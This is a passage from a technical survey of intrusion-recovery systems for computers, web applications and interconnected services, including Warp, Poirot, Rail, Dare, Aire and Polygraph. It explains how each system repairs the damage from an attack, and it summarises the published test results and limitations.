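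Like Taser, Retro depends on an intact kernel, since the kernel writes the log. Kim and colleagues rely on existing tools to protect the kernel, but acknowledge that people regularly find new flaws in it. They propose encrypting the log, which can make a kernel break-in worse because it may contain passwords and keys that the computer would not otherwise have stored.

Bacs and colleagues call the assumption of a safe kernel very strong and say it typically fails in practice. Their system, DiskDuster, records the computer from outside, at the virtual hardware level, and analyses the recording on a separate server. It can therefore trace an attack that reaches the kernel, and they used it to undo complicated Windows attacks after up to three days of recorded work.

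But DiskDuster relies on taint and does not re-execute legitimate work. If any part of a file contains malicious data, DiskDuster restores the whole file to an earlier version, and it leaves other suspicious files for the user to check. The analysis also runs about 20 times slower than normal, so it needs its own server. Because DiskDuster works outside the operating system, with bytes on a disk, it has no simple way to determine that a login needed only Alice's line of the password file. Retro is more precise because it runs inside the kernel, but an intruder can attack it there.

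In his 2014 thesis, Kim adds that Retro can change files too aggressively, which he believes keeps people from adopting it. Its repairs take effect immediately, and users cannot easily see what it did or why. He planned to show administrators the proposed repair as a script they could edit, and to keep the repaired files separate until someone approved them. He also lists features a business would need, such as undoing a repair and repairing a computer while people are using it.

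Kim considers Retro suitable for servers and workstations but a poor fit for web applications, because much of what users do there happens in their browsers, which Retro does not log. If a user read an attacker's text on a web page and then edited it, Retro would record the requests that reached the server, but not what the user saw or typed in between.

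## Warp: repairing a web application by patching its past

In a web application, such as a wiki or an online shop, users' browsers send requests to a server. For each request, the server runs the application's code, reads or changes a shared database and returns a page. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Warp, a recovery system for these applications that builds on Retro's repair loop.

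Retro needs a person to find the attack action and to deal with any network traffic that changes during repair. In a web application, it would also roll back the whole database file and re-run every query, even though most of the data belongs to users the attack didn't affect. Warp has a separate mechanism for each of these problems.

### A script that acts as Alice

The paper's main example is a company wiki that employees and customers share, where each person may edit only certain pages. An attacker, again called Eve, exploits a cross-site scripting bug. The application fails to clean up the text that users submit, so a script hidden in the text runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page.

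Eve saves a script to a public wiki page. When Alice opens that page, her browser runs the script, which sends requests to the wiki with Alice's permissions. These requests give Eve access to every page Alice can edit, and they also copy the script to some of those pages. Eve then uses her access to corrupt Alice's pages. Alice and her colleagues keep reading and editing the wiki, including the pages Eve has changed.

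The server's records don't show which requests Alice made and which the script made, because both came from her browser. Undoing everything her browser sent after the visit would destroy her legitimate edits, and it would be impractical for her to check every request by hand.

### Running old requests on patched code

Some time later, the wiki's developers discover the bug and publish a patch for one source file, `calendar.php`. Installing the patch stops new attacks but doesn't undo old ones. The administrator gives Warp the patch, the file's name and a past date, by default the oldest in the log. Warp applies the patch as of that date and re-executes every past request that loaded the file. Chandra and colleagues call this *retroactive patching*.

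If a request gives the same result on the patched code, it did not exploit the bug, and Warp leaves it alone. If the result differs, the request may have been an attack, so Warp keeps the new result and repairs whatever depended on the old one. The administrator doesn't need to find the attack or even know whether one occurred. In *Automated Intrusion Recovery for Web Applications*, a thesis on Warp and related systems, Chandra (2013) argues that this is also safer than a manual search, because an administrator could overlook an attack and leave its effects in place.

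In the wiki example, the repair goes like this:

1. Warp re-runs Eve's original edit. The patched code turns the script into harmless text before saving it.
2. Alice's visit to that page now returns a different page, so Warp repeats the visit in a copy of her browser.
3. The script no longer runs, so the copy never sends the requests that gave Eve access. Warp undoes their effects.
4. Eve's later edits to Alice's pages now fail for lack of permission, and the pages return to what they would have contained.
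5. Warp repeats Alice's own edits on the repaired pages.

Eve's first edit remains because she had permission to edit the public page and the patch only makes her text harmless. Someone still has to delete it.

To be able to re-run a request, Warp logs the request and the response, each database query with its result, and the source files the code loaded. It also logs the return values of functions that would give a different result the second time, such as the current date, a random number or a new session identifier. During repair, Warp matches calls to these functions, in order, with the original calls from the same place in the code, and reuses the old values. As with Retro, a mismatch creates extra work but does not make the repair wrong. For example, if a login produces a different session identifier, Warp has to re-execute every page visit that used the old one.

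An administrator's mistake, such as giving someone the wrong permissions, has no patch. Instead, the administrator finds the page visit in which the mistake happened and cancels that visit, and Warp repairs everything that followed from it.

Retroactive patching works only if the patch fixes the bug. The prototype also assumed that the application's code had not changed in any other way since the chosen date. Chandra and colleagues admitted that this was unrealistic, but expected to remove the assumption by logging each code change and reapplying it during repair.

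### Tracing one row through a rollback

Warp uses a *time-travel database*, which keeps every version of every row. Each version has a start time and an end time that show when it was valid. The current version has an end time of infinity. When a query changes a row, Warp sets the old version's end time and adds a new version.

Suppose the public page is row 5 of the wiki's table of pages. Eve adds the script at 10:00. At 11:00 Bob, a colleague who sees nothing odd, improves the greeting.

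| Start | End | Text of page 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10:00 | Welcome! |
| 10:00 | 11:00 | Welcome! + Eve's script |
| 11:00 | ∞ | Welcome to our wiki! + Eve's script |

To roll a row back to a time T, Warp deletes all versions that start at T or later and sets the end time of the last remaining version to infinity. Rolling back to 10:00 removes the two later versions and leaves "Welcome!" as the current text. Warp then repeats Eve's edit on the patched code and Bob's edit on the result:

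| Start | End | Text of page 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10:00 | Welcome! |
| 10:00 | 11:00 | Welcome! + the script as plain text |
| 11:00 | ∞ | Welcome to our wiki! + the script as plain text |

The other rows in the table stay as they are, so Warp doesn't have to repeat anyone's edits to them.

### Which queries the change affects

After changing a row, Warp must work out which later queries might have read it. If Warp treated the table as one object, every read would depend on every earlier write, and these false dependencies would force Warp to re-execute almost everything. Repeating every read to check whether its result had changed would be exact but slow.

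Warp instead divides each table into *partitions* according to the columns that queries usually search, such as a page's title or its last editor. It determines which partitions a query reads from the query's WHERE clause, which specifies the rows to use. For writes, it records the column values of the rows that changed. In an example from Chandra and colleagues' conference talk, one query updates the row with ID 5 and another asks for all pages in the category Science. The queries mention different columns, but the log records that row 5 is in Science, so the second query may depend on the first, while a query for pages about sport does not.

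If Warp cannot tell from the WHERE clause which partitions a query reads, it assumes the query reads all of them. This assumption can add false dependencies but does not miss real ones. Warp then re-runs each possibly affected query and compares the result with the logged one (an equivalence check). It repeats the page visit behind the query only if the results differ.

The programmer or administrator has to choose the partition columns. For MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, this took 89 lines of annotation for 42 tables and required no changes to the application's code.

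A query that reads several rows must read them all as they were at the same moment. Warp may have repaired only some of those rows, so it reads the others in the versions that were valid when the query first ran.

Queries that write several rows are harder, because repair can change which rows they match. Suppose a moderator locks every page in the category Drafts. Pages 5 and 6 belong there, but Eve has moved page 6 out and page 8 in, so the original query locks pages 5 and 8. The repaired query should lock pages 5 and 6. Warp handles this with *two-phase re-execution*:

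1. It runs only the WHERE clause on the repaired data, which returns pages 5 and 6.
2. It rolls back those pages and the pages the original query changed, here 5, 6 and 8, to just before the write. Then it runs the write.

If Warp rolled back only the pages that match now, page 8 would stay locked.

### Keeping the site open during repair

Warp lets people use the site while it repairs the database, by keeping two *repair generations* of the data. Users work in the current generation, while Warp does all its rollbacks and repeated queries in the next one. Two further columns in each row show which generations the row belongs to, so a version removed from the next generation stays visible to users during the repair.

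Users may change data while Warp is repairing it. Warp repeats those changes in the next generation and directly copies any changes made to unaffected data. Near the end of the repair, it briefly suspends the web server, applies the last requests and switches everyone to the repaired generation.

The online repair algorithm of Jajodia and colleagues blocked access to damaged items until they were clean. Warp never locks users out of a page in this way, but users continue to see and build on corrupted data until Warp switches to the repaired state. This leaves more to repair, and a shop showing a false price could take more bad orders.

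### Replaying what users did in their browsers

Warp can repeat Alice's edits because an extension in her browser logs what she does and uploads the log to the server. The extension records each click and keystroke along with its target on the page, such as a particular link or text box. It also labels each request with the page visit it came from.

During repair, Warp opens the repaired page in a browser on the server, with Alice's cookies, and repeats her actions on the same elements, so Alice doesn't need to be online. Recording mouse positions instead would be less reliable. In Chandra's example, an attack adds an invisible element that shifts the rest of the page slightly. Removing it moves a link that the user clicked, so a replay by screen position would miss the link, but one by page element would still find it.

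Warp handles typed text with a three-way merge. It finds what the user changed from the text originally shown in the box, then applies those changes to the text in the same box on the repaired page. This is how Bob's new greeting survives in the example above.

To measure how much the extension helps, Chandra and colleagues staged three versions of a script attack, each with eight victims who then edited wiki pages. The table shows how many victims had a conflict after repair:

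| What the script did | No extension | Extension without text merging | Full extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Added text to the victim's page | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Overwrote the victim's page | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Conflicts are unavoidable in the last case, because the victims had edited text that would not have existed without the attack. Warp queues such conflicts and continues the repair, assuming for now that the user's later requests stay the same. When the user next logs in, a page explains which action Warp could not repeat. The prototype only let the user cancel the whole page visit, so they had to redo any legitimate changes by hand.

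Replay can also succeed when it shouldn't. Suppose a banking site showed a customer a balance of $1,000, and repair corrects it to $2,000. The customer might have acted differently after seeing the correct balance, but every click still works on the repaired page, so Warp reports no conflict. Chandra describes a similar false negative, in which an attacker changes the instructions beside a form and a user fills it in wrongly. Warp restores the instructions but enters the same wrong answer again. A programmer can write a rule that raises a conflict in such cases, but must anticipate them.

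The extension's logs can include passwords that users typed. If a victim hasn't installed the extension, Warp can only warn that their browser may have received a malicious page and leave them to check their later changes.

### Six attacks on MediaWiki

Chandra and colleagues tested Warp on five known MediaWiki bugs and one administrator's mistake. Each test had 100 users who logged in, read pages and edited them. In each of the five bug tests, one user was the attacker and three were victims.

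- In a stored script attack, the attacker saves a script in a wiki page, as Eve did.
- In a reflected script attack, the script is part of a request, and the server sends it back in the resulting page.
- In an SQL injection, the attacker hides a database command in ordinary input. Here the command added the word "attack" to every wiki page.
- In login forgery, a malicious website logs the victim out of the wiki and in again under the attacker's account, so the victim's edits appear under the wrong name.
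- In clickjacking, a malicious website loads the wiki in an invisible frame, and victims click on it without knowing.
- In the permission error, an administrator gives a user access by mistake, and the user edits pages that should have been off limits.

Warp repaired all six. For the five bugs, the administrator only had to supply the patch.

| Attack | Page visits re-executed | Repair time (seconds) | Original run (seconds) | Users with conflicts |
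|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored script | 14 of 1,007 | 16.74 | 179.22 | 0 |
| Reflected script | 14 of 1,011 | 17.87 | 180.04 | 0 |
| SQL injection | 22 of 1,005 | 29.70 | 177.82 | 0 |
| Permission error | 13 of 1,000 | 10.75 | 176.52 | 1 |
| Login forgery | 1,005 of 1,005 | 1,644.53 | 174.97 | 0 |
| Clickjacking | 1,011 of 1,011 | 1,751.74 | 174.31 | 3 |

The conflicts were reasonable. The three clickjacking victims had not meant to use the wiki at that moment, so they could cancel the visit. In the permission case, the user with the conflict had made an edit that was no longer allowed. Login forgery caused no conflicts, even though Warp had to move the victims' edits from the attacker's account to their own.

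The test scenarios deliberately mixed the attackers' changes with legitimate work, which makes the result more convincing. But each scenario had only about ten page visits per user, too few to show how many conflicts would build up over two weeks on a real site.

### When a patch affects every request

Repairing the stored script attack took less than a tenth as long as the original run, while repairing login forgery took more than nine times as long. The difference comes from the patches. The fix for login forgery adds a hidden random value to every login form, and all 100 users had logged in, which probably explains why Warp had to repeat everything. The fix for clickjacking changes every page the server sends.

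At the same ratio, re-executing 14 days of work on a fully loaded server would take more than four months. Chandra and colleagues blamed the slowness on their unoptimised repair program, written in Python, and expected a faster language to help a great deal. That program accounted for 1,222 of the 1,645 seconds in the login forgery test, but even without those seconds, the repair would have taken more than twice as long as the original run.

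When the patch affects few requests, repair time depends much less on the size of the site. With 5,000 users instead of 100, the workload was about 50 times larger, but repairing the two script attacks and the permission error took only about three to four times as long. Repairing the SQL injection took nine times as long because it had altered every page, and Warp had to roll them all back. Repair time also depends on when the victims are attacked. When the victims of the reflected script attack came early in the test instead of at the end, Warp still repeated 14 page visits, but it repeated 1,800 queries instead of 258, and the repair took 67 seconds.

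In normal use, Warp reduced the number of page visits the server could handle by 24% for reading and 27% for editing. During a repair, throughput fell by roughly another quarter to a third. These tests used one core of a 3.07 GHz Intel Core i7, an ordinary processor in 2011. With the server under constant full load, the logs and old row versions took up 2 to 3.2 GB a day. At the higher rate, covering the nearly 400 days that the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed hidden would take about 1.3 TB, so storage is unlikely to limit Warp's recovery window.

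### Taint tracking for web applications

A year before Warp, *Data Recovery for Web Applications* (Akkuş and Goel, 2010) described a tool that repairs data using taint instead of re-execution. The tool was intended for accidental damage. In one of the paper's examples, an electronics retailer entered the wrong price for a product and had to cancel every purchase that depended on it. In another, a bug in the website software Drupal deleted all comments on a site if two administrators tried to delete the same one.

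The administrator first names the request that caused the damage. The tool then repeats logged requests in a test environment and follows the tainted data through the application's code to tell which of a request's queries used that data. It also looks for links through database rows or fields and through users' sessions. As with Taser, the administrator can choose stricter or looser policies. Finally, the tool reverses the affected changes with compensating transactions.

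Chandra and colleagues reproduced four of the five bugs from that study and compared the results. The fifth was in WordPress, which does not run on the database that Warp uses.

| Bug | False positives, taint tool | With some tables on a white list | False positives, Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drupal: lost votes | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| Drupal: lost comments | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Gallery2: removed permissions | 82 | 10 | 0 |
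| Gallery2: resized images | 119 | 0 | 0 |

For each bug, these figures come from the best policy that missed no damage, but an administrator would not know in advance which policy that was. The white list removed nearly all the false positives, but someone had to choose the right tables for it, whereas Warp needed only the patch. Chandra and colleagues also write that Warp never has false negatives, which is too strong given the wrongly completed form in Chandra's thesis.

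Warp is weaker against an attacker who gets beyond the application. It assumes that the web server, the database and the software that runs the application's code are secure, and that the attacker cannot start other programs on the server. *Ancora* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that systems of this kind cannot track commands that an exploit runs outside the application, and require changes to the underlying software that few companies would accept.

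Ancora requires less extensive changes. It marks where each request begins and ends in the operating system's log, then follows every program that a malicious request started and every file those programs wrote. It identifies the request's database changes using the network connection and the exact period when the request was active. It then restores a clean snapshot and replays only the legitimate operations. In tests of 20 known vulnerabilities in 10 applications, with up to 150 simultaneous connections, Ancora recovered the data with 99.9% accuracy. Response times rose by up to 19.8%.

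Ancora requires someone to identify the malicious request first, which retroactive patching avoids. It also replays other users' logged database operations unchanged, without rerunning the application, so an invoice that a legitimate user created from a false price would presumably keep its wrong total.

### Poirot: a faster search for past attacks

Sometimes an administrator only wants to know whether anyone exploited a bug before the patch. In *Efficient patch-based auditing for web application vulnerabilities*, Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich give the example of GitHub, a site for sharing program code, where a bug let any user replace another user's access key. The patch changed one line, but GitHub could not easily tell who had exploited the bug, so it disabled all the keys and asked every user to confirm theirs.

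To answer this question, their 2012 system Poirot runs each past request with and without the patch. If the page, the database queries or any other effects differ, it reports the request as a possible attack. This would take twice as long as rerunning all the requests once, so Poirot uses several shortcuts.

During normal operation, Poirot logs which small blocks of code each request ran. It skips requests that never ran a changed block, since they cannot have exploited the bug. Warp is less precise because it repeats every request that loaded the changed file, even those that never ran the buggy code.

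For the remaining requests, Poirot runs the shared code only once. When it reaches a function that the patch changed, it splits into two processes, one with the old function and one with the new, and compares what they do. If the results match, one process stops and the other continues. After the last changed function, Poirot can stop, because the rest of the run would be the same with either version.

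Poirot also avoids repeating work between similar requests. If 100 people opened the same wiki page, their requests probably followed the same path through the code and differed only in details such as the network address. Poirot runs one request in full and saves every intermediate result that doesn't depend on those details. For the others, it runs only the instructions that depend on those details. An average request had about 200,000 instructions, and the shortened versions had between 96 and 5,427, depending on the patch.

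The researchers tested 34 MediaWiki security patches on 100,000 requests modelled on real Wikipedia traffic, which had taken 3.4 hours to run. For 29 patches, Poirot needed less than 0.2 seconds to establish that no request had used the changed code. Every request had used the code changed by the other five, and Poirot took 4 to 17 minutes for each of those patches. The researchers estimate that Warp would have needed 1.4 days, based on its speed in the slow MediaWiki tests.

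Poirot reduced the server's throughput by about 15% on this traffic. It had no false positives for 33 of the patches. For the clickjacking patch, it reported every request as suspicious, because the fix adds a line to every response. It would probably do the same with any patch that adds a feature along with a security fix.

Poirot finds the request that exploited the bug but does not repair anything. Because it replays logged query results instead of rolling back the database, it misses later requests that used the damaged data. In his thesis, Chandra combines the two systems, using Poirot to find the suspicious requests quickly and Warp to repair their effects.

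### Rail: working out what leaked

Neither system can take back information that an attacker has already read. Stolen passwords are a problem for both, because patching the bug that exposed Alice's password does not undo the attacker's later logins with it. If Alice can identify which browsers were hers, Warp can undo the actions taken from the others. An administrator can also change Alice's password retroactively, but this may undo some of her own work.

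A company can still find out whose data leaked, which may save it a lot of money. *Identifying information disclosure in web applications with retroactive auditing*, by Chen, Kim and colleagues, describes a break-in at the University of Maryland. The university paid for credit monitoring for 309,079 people because it could not tell whose records the attacker had seen. A manual check took about a month and found that only a handful of people's information had leaked.

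Their system, Rail, applies retroactive patching to this problem. It records which data items the application sent to each user session. After the administrator fixes the bug or mistake, Rail repeats the affected requests and compares the two sets:

leaked items = items sent originally − items sent in the replay

Suppose a bug in a homework website lets a student pose as staff and read everyone's answers. On the corrected code, the same request returns only the student's own answers. Rail reports all the other students' answers as leaked, along with the session's time and network address.

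Random values make this comparison difficult. Suppose a program creates administrator accounts for Alice, Mallory and Bob, in that order, and gives each a random password. The site's owner later learns that Mallory should not have had an account, removes the name and starts a replay. Retro and Warp reuse random values in their original order, so Bob would get Mallory's old password and his recorded logins would fail. In Warp, this kind of mismatch mostly causes extra work, but Rail's report would be wrong, because it would list as leaked everything that Bob had legitimately read.

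Programmers using Rail therefore label each random value with its purpose, such as "Bob's password", and Rail reuses the value with the same label. In one test, a homework site paired 30 students at random to review each other's work, and a staff member then cancelled a malicious student's account. With labels, Rail reported two items, both directly connected to that account. Without labels, it reported 16 items, 14 of which were false.

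Chen and colleagues tested Rail on three real applications, with ordinary users active in the background:

| Incident | Items users read | Reported as leaked | False reports | Missed leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student given staff access by mistake | 1,121 | 193 | 0 | 0 |
| Surgeon's password stolen | 3,521 | 197 | 1 | 0 |
| Bug exposing email addresses | 23 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary access log would have listed every item in the first column of numbers, and the administrator would have had to decide which accesses were improper. In the password case, the administrator had to identify the attacker's first login and cancel it. Rail then also found the data that the attacker had read through a second account created during the break-in. Rail's only false report was the record of that account, which other surgeons had seen in their list of users.

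Replays of recordings about ten minutes long took between 3 and 61 seconds. Rail reduced throughput by less than 5% on a lightly loaded server and by about 22% on an overloaded one. Programmers had to change fewer than 25 lines in each application, though they also had to choose suitable labels. Rail covers only data that leaves through the application's normal pages and messages, so it would miss an attacker who copied the database directly from the server.

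## Dare and Aire: repair when the damage has spread to other machines and services

Retro repairs one computer and Warp repairs one web application, but an intruder who gets into one machine often uses it to reach others. On 26 January 2011, the administrators of SourceForge, which hosted more than 300,000 open-source software projects, discovered an attack that had spread to several of their servers. Kim and colleagues describe how the administrators locked down the servers and searched the logs. Two days later they reset the passwords of two million accounts, because they had found signs that the intruder had tried to capture passwords and could not tell whether the attempt had succeeded. They then compared the projects' files with the last backup from before the attack, and reinstalled the servers. The clean-up took the whole team five days, and several services were down in the meantime.

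Each machine keeps its own log, so no single log records the whole attack. If the machines belong to different organisations, no administrator can order a repair on all of them, and some may be offline when the repair starts. Dare (2012) handles separate logs under a common administrator. Aire (2013) also handles machines that are offline or belong to different organisations.

### Dare: joining the logs of two machines

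Dare runs an extended version of Retro on every machine in a group. Each machine records its network connections in its own action history, so Dare has to match the records that describe the same connection. Network addresses and port numbers are not enough, because computers reuse port numbers. Dare therefore assigns each connection a random token and sends it with the data. Both machines log the token, which lets Dare join their dependency graphs.

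Kim and colleagues tested a simplified version of the SourceForge attack. An attacker logs in to a gateway, the machine that faces the internet, and from there to an internal machine. The repair goes like this:

1. The administrator names the login on the gateway as the attack action. Dare rolls the gateway back and removes the login.
2. Without that login, the gateway would never have connected to the internal machine. The gateway's repair program sends the internal machine a *rollback* message with the connection's token.
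3. The internal machine rolls back its end of the connection and begins its own repair.
4. The gateway sends a *done* message once it has repaired its end. The internal machine then undoes the attacker's session and everything that followed from it.

If a legitimate connection would have carried different data without the attack, both machines rerun it from the start. Retro had to pause for human input at this point because it controlled only one end of the connection.

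Dare avoids many of these reruns by checking whether a re-executed program sends the same bytes as before. If it does, Dare gives it the recorded reply without involving the other machine. Dare compares bytes instead of system calls because network timing can split the same data differently across calls on each run.

An intruder could also forge repair messages, so the machines authenticate them with a shared secret key. Anyone who stole that key could presumably order a repair on any machine in the group.

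Retro handled long-running servers poorly because it could restart them only from the beginning. Regularly saving copies of a running login server would take 0.6 seconds and 4 MB each time. Instead, Dare lets developers mark the moments when a server has finished one request and is waiting for the next. During repair, Dare restarts the server and re-executes only what came after the last mark before the attack. It normally cannot rely on later marks, because the intruder may have taken over the running server. It can rely on them if the server hands every connection to a separate process and never handles network data itself.

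In the test, five users logged in before the attacker and five afterwards. Repair took 0.44 seconds with the marks and 3.7 seconds without them. The test shows that the mechanism works, but not how well it would work on a site like SourceForge, because this was an early prototype and the users did little except log in and add lines to a log file. Each machine is also unavailable during its repair, and Dare cannot add a connection that the attack prevented. Like Retro, it needs someone to identify every login with a stolen password, which would have been a serious problem with two million accounts possibly compromised.

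### Aire: four kinds of repair message

Dare's machines accept each other's repair orders because the same people run them, which is usually not the case for web services. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) gives the example of a small company that keeps customer records with one service and employee records with another, and manages permissions for both through a third. An attacker who exploits a bug in the permissions service can give herself access to the employee records and change them.

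Aire has no central coordinator, because no organisation would have the trust of every service. Waiting for all the services to be online would also delay the repair, and an attacker could prolong the delay by involving her own server in the attack and keeping it offline.

In Aire, each service repairs its own data much as Warp does. If the repair changes anything the service previously sent to another service, it sends that other service a repair message. The examples in the table assume that the small firm's price list is a web service that exchanges data with an online shop.

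| Message | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `replace` | corrects a past request | the price list sent the shop $10 instead of $100 |
| `delete` | cancels a past request | the price list sent the shop a product that the attacker invented |
| `create` | adds a request that should have happened | the attack blocked a price update |
| `replace_response` | corrects a past answer | the shop asked for the price and got $10 |

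A repair message has to identify the old request or answer, so Aire attaches an identifier to each one during normal operation and both sides keep it.

A `create` message must also specify when the missing request should have happened, but the services have no common clock. The sender therefore names two of its own requests, the last one before that moment and the first one after it, and the receiver runs the new request between them. This does not determine the new request's order relative to requests from other services, but Chandra and colleagues had not found a case that needed that ordering.

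Clients normally contact services, but to correct an old answer, the service has to contact its former client. Each request therefore includes an address for later corrections. To guard against impostors, the service sends only a token to that address. The client then contacts the service in the normal way, checks its security certificate and collects the correction.

### Repairing without waiting for the others

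Aire's repair is *asynchronous*, meaning that each service repairs itself as soon as it can and queues its messages for any service that is unavailable. If a re-executed request needs an answer from an unavailable service, Aire gives the application a time-out error, which web applications have to handle anyway, and continues the repair. When the other service processes the message, it returns the real answer and Aire repairs the request again.

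Chandra and colleagues argue informally that this process reaches the right result. Suppose every service's history is correct up to a certain moment. The service that sent the next message affected by the attack then has only correct inputs, so re-execution produces the correct message. Once the recipient has repaired itself, all the histories are correct up to a slightly later moment, and so on until the present. The argument requires every service to eventually come online and accept its repair messages. Re-execution must also give the same result each time, which Aire ensures by reusing recorded values, as Warp does.

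### What a half-repaired system looks like

Until all the messages arrive, some services show repaired data and others don't. Suppose a file in Amazon S3, a storage service, contains *a*, and an attacker overwrites it with *b*. A program reads *b*. S3 then repairs the file, and the program reads *a* before it receives the correction to its first read. To the program, this looks the same as if another client had written *a* between the two reads.

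Chandra and colleagues give developers a rule that a repair must look like ordinary requests made in the present by one more client. Web service developers already have to allow for other clients changing the data at any time, so software that does this properly needs no changes.

Some services provide guarantees that a repair would break. A lock service, for example, guarantees that only one program holds a lock at a time. If repair gives the lock to a different program, both may run for a while as if they held it, a conflict that no ordinary client could have caused.

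A service that guarantees it will never delete old versions has a similar problem. Suppose a file's versions are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the attacker created *b*. Deleting *b* would break the guarantee. Adding a corrected version at the end would not, but the list of versions would then contradict the corrected answers that Aire sends about the past. The solution is to let the history branch. The service keeps the old chain, adds a second chain containing *a*, *c* and *d*, and marks the second one as current. Chandra and colleagues examined ten popular services. All ten offered simple reading and writing, and five also kept versions and would need branches if they did not already have them.

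A half-repaired state may still be unsafe to act on, because the rule guarantees only that the state is possible. For example, an online shop that has not yet processed its repair message would keep selling pumps for $10.

### Who may change a service's past

If anyone who knew a request's identifier could send a repair message to change it, an intruder who broke into one service could use the identifiers stored there to change old requests at many others.

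Aire therefore requires credentials with every repair message and leaves the application to accept or reject the repair. The application's developer writes a function called `authorize`, which receives the original request and the proposed correction. The function can also read the database as it stood at the time of the original request, for instance to look up who made it. If `authorize` allows the repair, Aire re-executes the corrected request, which must still pass the application's normal permission checks.

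Each service can set its own policy for accepting repairs. One might require a stronger login for repairs than for everyday use, and a social network might reject repairs from an app that the user has since removed. The test applications accepted a repair only on behalf of the user who had made the original request. This prevents other people from changing a user's requests, but an intruder with that user's valid credentials could presumably change past requests as well as make new ones.

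A refusal may just mean that the sender's credentials have expired. Aire then keeps the message and notifies the sending application, which can ask the user to log in again and retry.

### Four attacks, and services that did not answer

Chandra and colleagues knew of no real attacks that had spread between web services in this way, so they built four. The first used three existing programs totaling 183,000 lines of code: the question-and-answer forum Askbot, the code-sharing site Dpaste, and a login service. An administrator mistakenly switches on a test setting that makes the login service confirm any email address. The attacker signs up to Askbot as somebody else and posts a question containing code, which Askbot copies to Dpaste. A user downloads the code, and Askbot includes the question in its daily email.

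To repair this, the administrator cancels the request that changed the setting. The login service corrects its old answer to Askbot, so the email check now fails. Askbot removes the attacker's account and question, re-executes the requests of users who had seen the question, and tells Dpaste to delete the code. The download and the email require compensating actions: the user who downloaded the code gets a notification, and Askbot's administrator receives the text the email should have had.

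The other three attacks used a spreadsheet program that the researchers wrote. In one, an administrator adds the attacker to a master list of permissions, which a script copies to two other spreadsheet servers. In another, the administrator leaves the master list open to everyone and the attacker adds herself. In the third, the attacker corrupts a cell on one server and a script copies it to the other.

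Aire undid all four attacks and kept the legitimate changes. However, each attack began with an administrator's mistake, which is easier to identify than a skilled break-in. Chandra's thesis presents both Aire and Warp's retroactive patching, which could start a repair without anyone finding the attack, but the tests of Aire did not use retroactive patching.

In a test with Dpaste offline, the login service and Askbot still repaired themselves, which closed the security hole immediately, and Dpaste deleted the code when it came back. In a run where Dpaste never came back, Aire stopped trying and alerted Askbot's administrator. In a spreadsheet test, one server rejected the repair messages because the user's access tokens had expired, and it stayed unrepaired until that user logged in and renewed them. The server was still running, so the attacker presumably kept her access to it until then.

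Adapting the applications took little work. The `authorize` function needed 55 lines, retrying failed repairs in the spreadsheet program took 26, and adding branches to its version history took 44. Most of Aire's own code, nearly 6,000 lines, is in Django, the framework all these applications run on, and in a separate repair program.

### Aire's costs and limits

The speed tests used one core of a 2.8 GHz Intel Core i7, ordinary hardware for the time. Aire cut the number of requests Askbot could handle by 19% for reading and 30% for writing. At full load, its logs grew by 8 GB a day for reading and 12 GB a day for writing. Chandra and colleagues write that a 3 TB drive would hold a year of logs even at the higher rate, but the drive would fill in about 250 days. That would still cover the 122-day median for espionage that Kutscher reports.

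The repair test repeated the first attack with 100 legitimate users:

| Service | Requests re-executed | Repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | 2 of 9 | 0.1 seconds |
| Askbot | 105 of 2,196 | 84 seconds |
| Dpaste | 1 of 496 | 3.9 seconds |

Askbot's original run took 178 seconds, so repeating 5% of its requests took almost half that time. The prototype took about ten times as long to repair a request as to run it normally. At that rate, repairing an attack that affected more than a tenth of all requests would take longer than the original run. In the spreadsheet tests, every request checked the list of permissions, so Aire had to re-execute everything since the faulty list arrived. Unlike Warp, Aire also takes a service offline while repairing it.

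Aire's most serious limitation is that both ends of an exchange must run it. If one does not, repair stops there and an administrator has to continue by hand. The same problem arises with the outside services that AI agents call. Aire also doesn't follow attacks through users' browsers, and it assumes that the operating system and database are intact. If a repair message concerns a request from before a service's recovery window, Aire treats that service as permanently unavailable.

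### Polygraph: cleaning up synchronised copies

Recovery is simpler when several devices hold copies of the same data, such as an address book on a desktop computer, a laptop and a phone. Each device can change its copy between periodic synchronisations. If a thief edits contacts on a stolen phone, synchronisation spreads the false entries and overwrites good ones. *Effective and Efficient Compromise Recovery for Weakly Consistent Replication* (Kotla, Marshall and colleagues, 2009) describes Polygraph, which repairs this damage by tracking taint, without re-executing anything.

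The earlier patent application *Weakly-consistent Distributed Collection Compromised Replica Recovery* (Rodeheffer, Saraswati and colleagues, 2008), by several of the same researchers, contains an example with three devices. In the version below, a thief takes the phone at time 4.

| Item | What happened | After recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laptop creates it (time 1), phone edits it (2), laptop edits it (3) | laptop's version from time 3 |
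| 2 | desktop creates it (2), phone edits it (3), laptop edits it (5) | laptop's version from time 5 |
| 3 | thief creates it on the phone (5), laptop edits it (6) | gone |
| 4 | desktop creates it (5), thief edits it on the phone (6) | desktop's version from time 5 |

Restoring a backup from time 4 would have lost the laptop's last edit to item 2 and all of item 4. Removing everything the phone had ever influenced would also have lost the changes its owner made to items 1 and 2.

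To separate these cases, each version carries a *taint vector*, which lists, for each device, the latest version that influenced it. Mahajan, Kotla and colleagues explained in their talk on Polygraph that one entry per device is enough, because if the phone's latest contribution came before the theft, all its earlier ones did too. An archive keeps every version it receives in order of arrival, so it shows what the phone had sent before the theft. It also holds good versions that the thief's edits replaced, such as the desktop's version of item 4. If the owner made a change just before the theft and the phone synchronised it only afterwards, Polygraph would presumably treat that change as the thief's.

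The other devices keep their untainted versions during recovery, so Polygraph doesn't have to copy everything again from a backup. Kotla and colleagues report that it copied data again only when necessary. Polygraph relies on someone to report which device was compromised and when, and on the archive and the synchronisation software being intact.

Kim and colleagues write that Polygraph has false positives like Taser's. Item 3 would be one if the laptop's owner had replaced the thief's entry with a real contact, because Polygraph would still delete that contact. Polygraph does keep legitimate changes made after the theft as long as they did not build on the thief's, so Chandra and colleagues are too harsh when they say that it does not try to preserve legitimate actions at all.

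## Shuttle and Sanare: adding recovery to applications already in use

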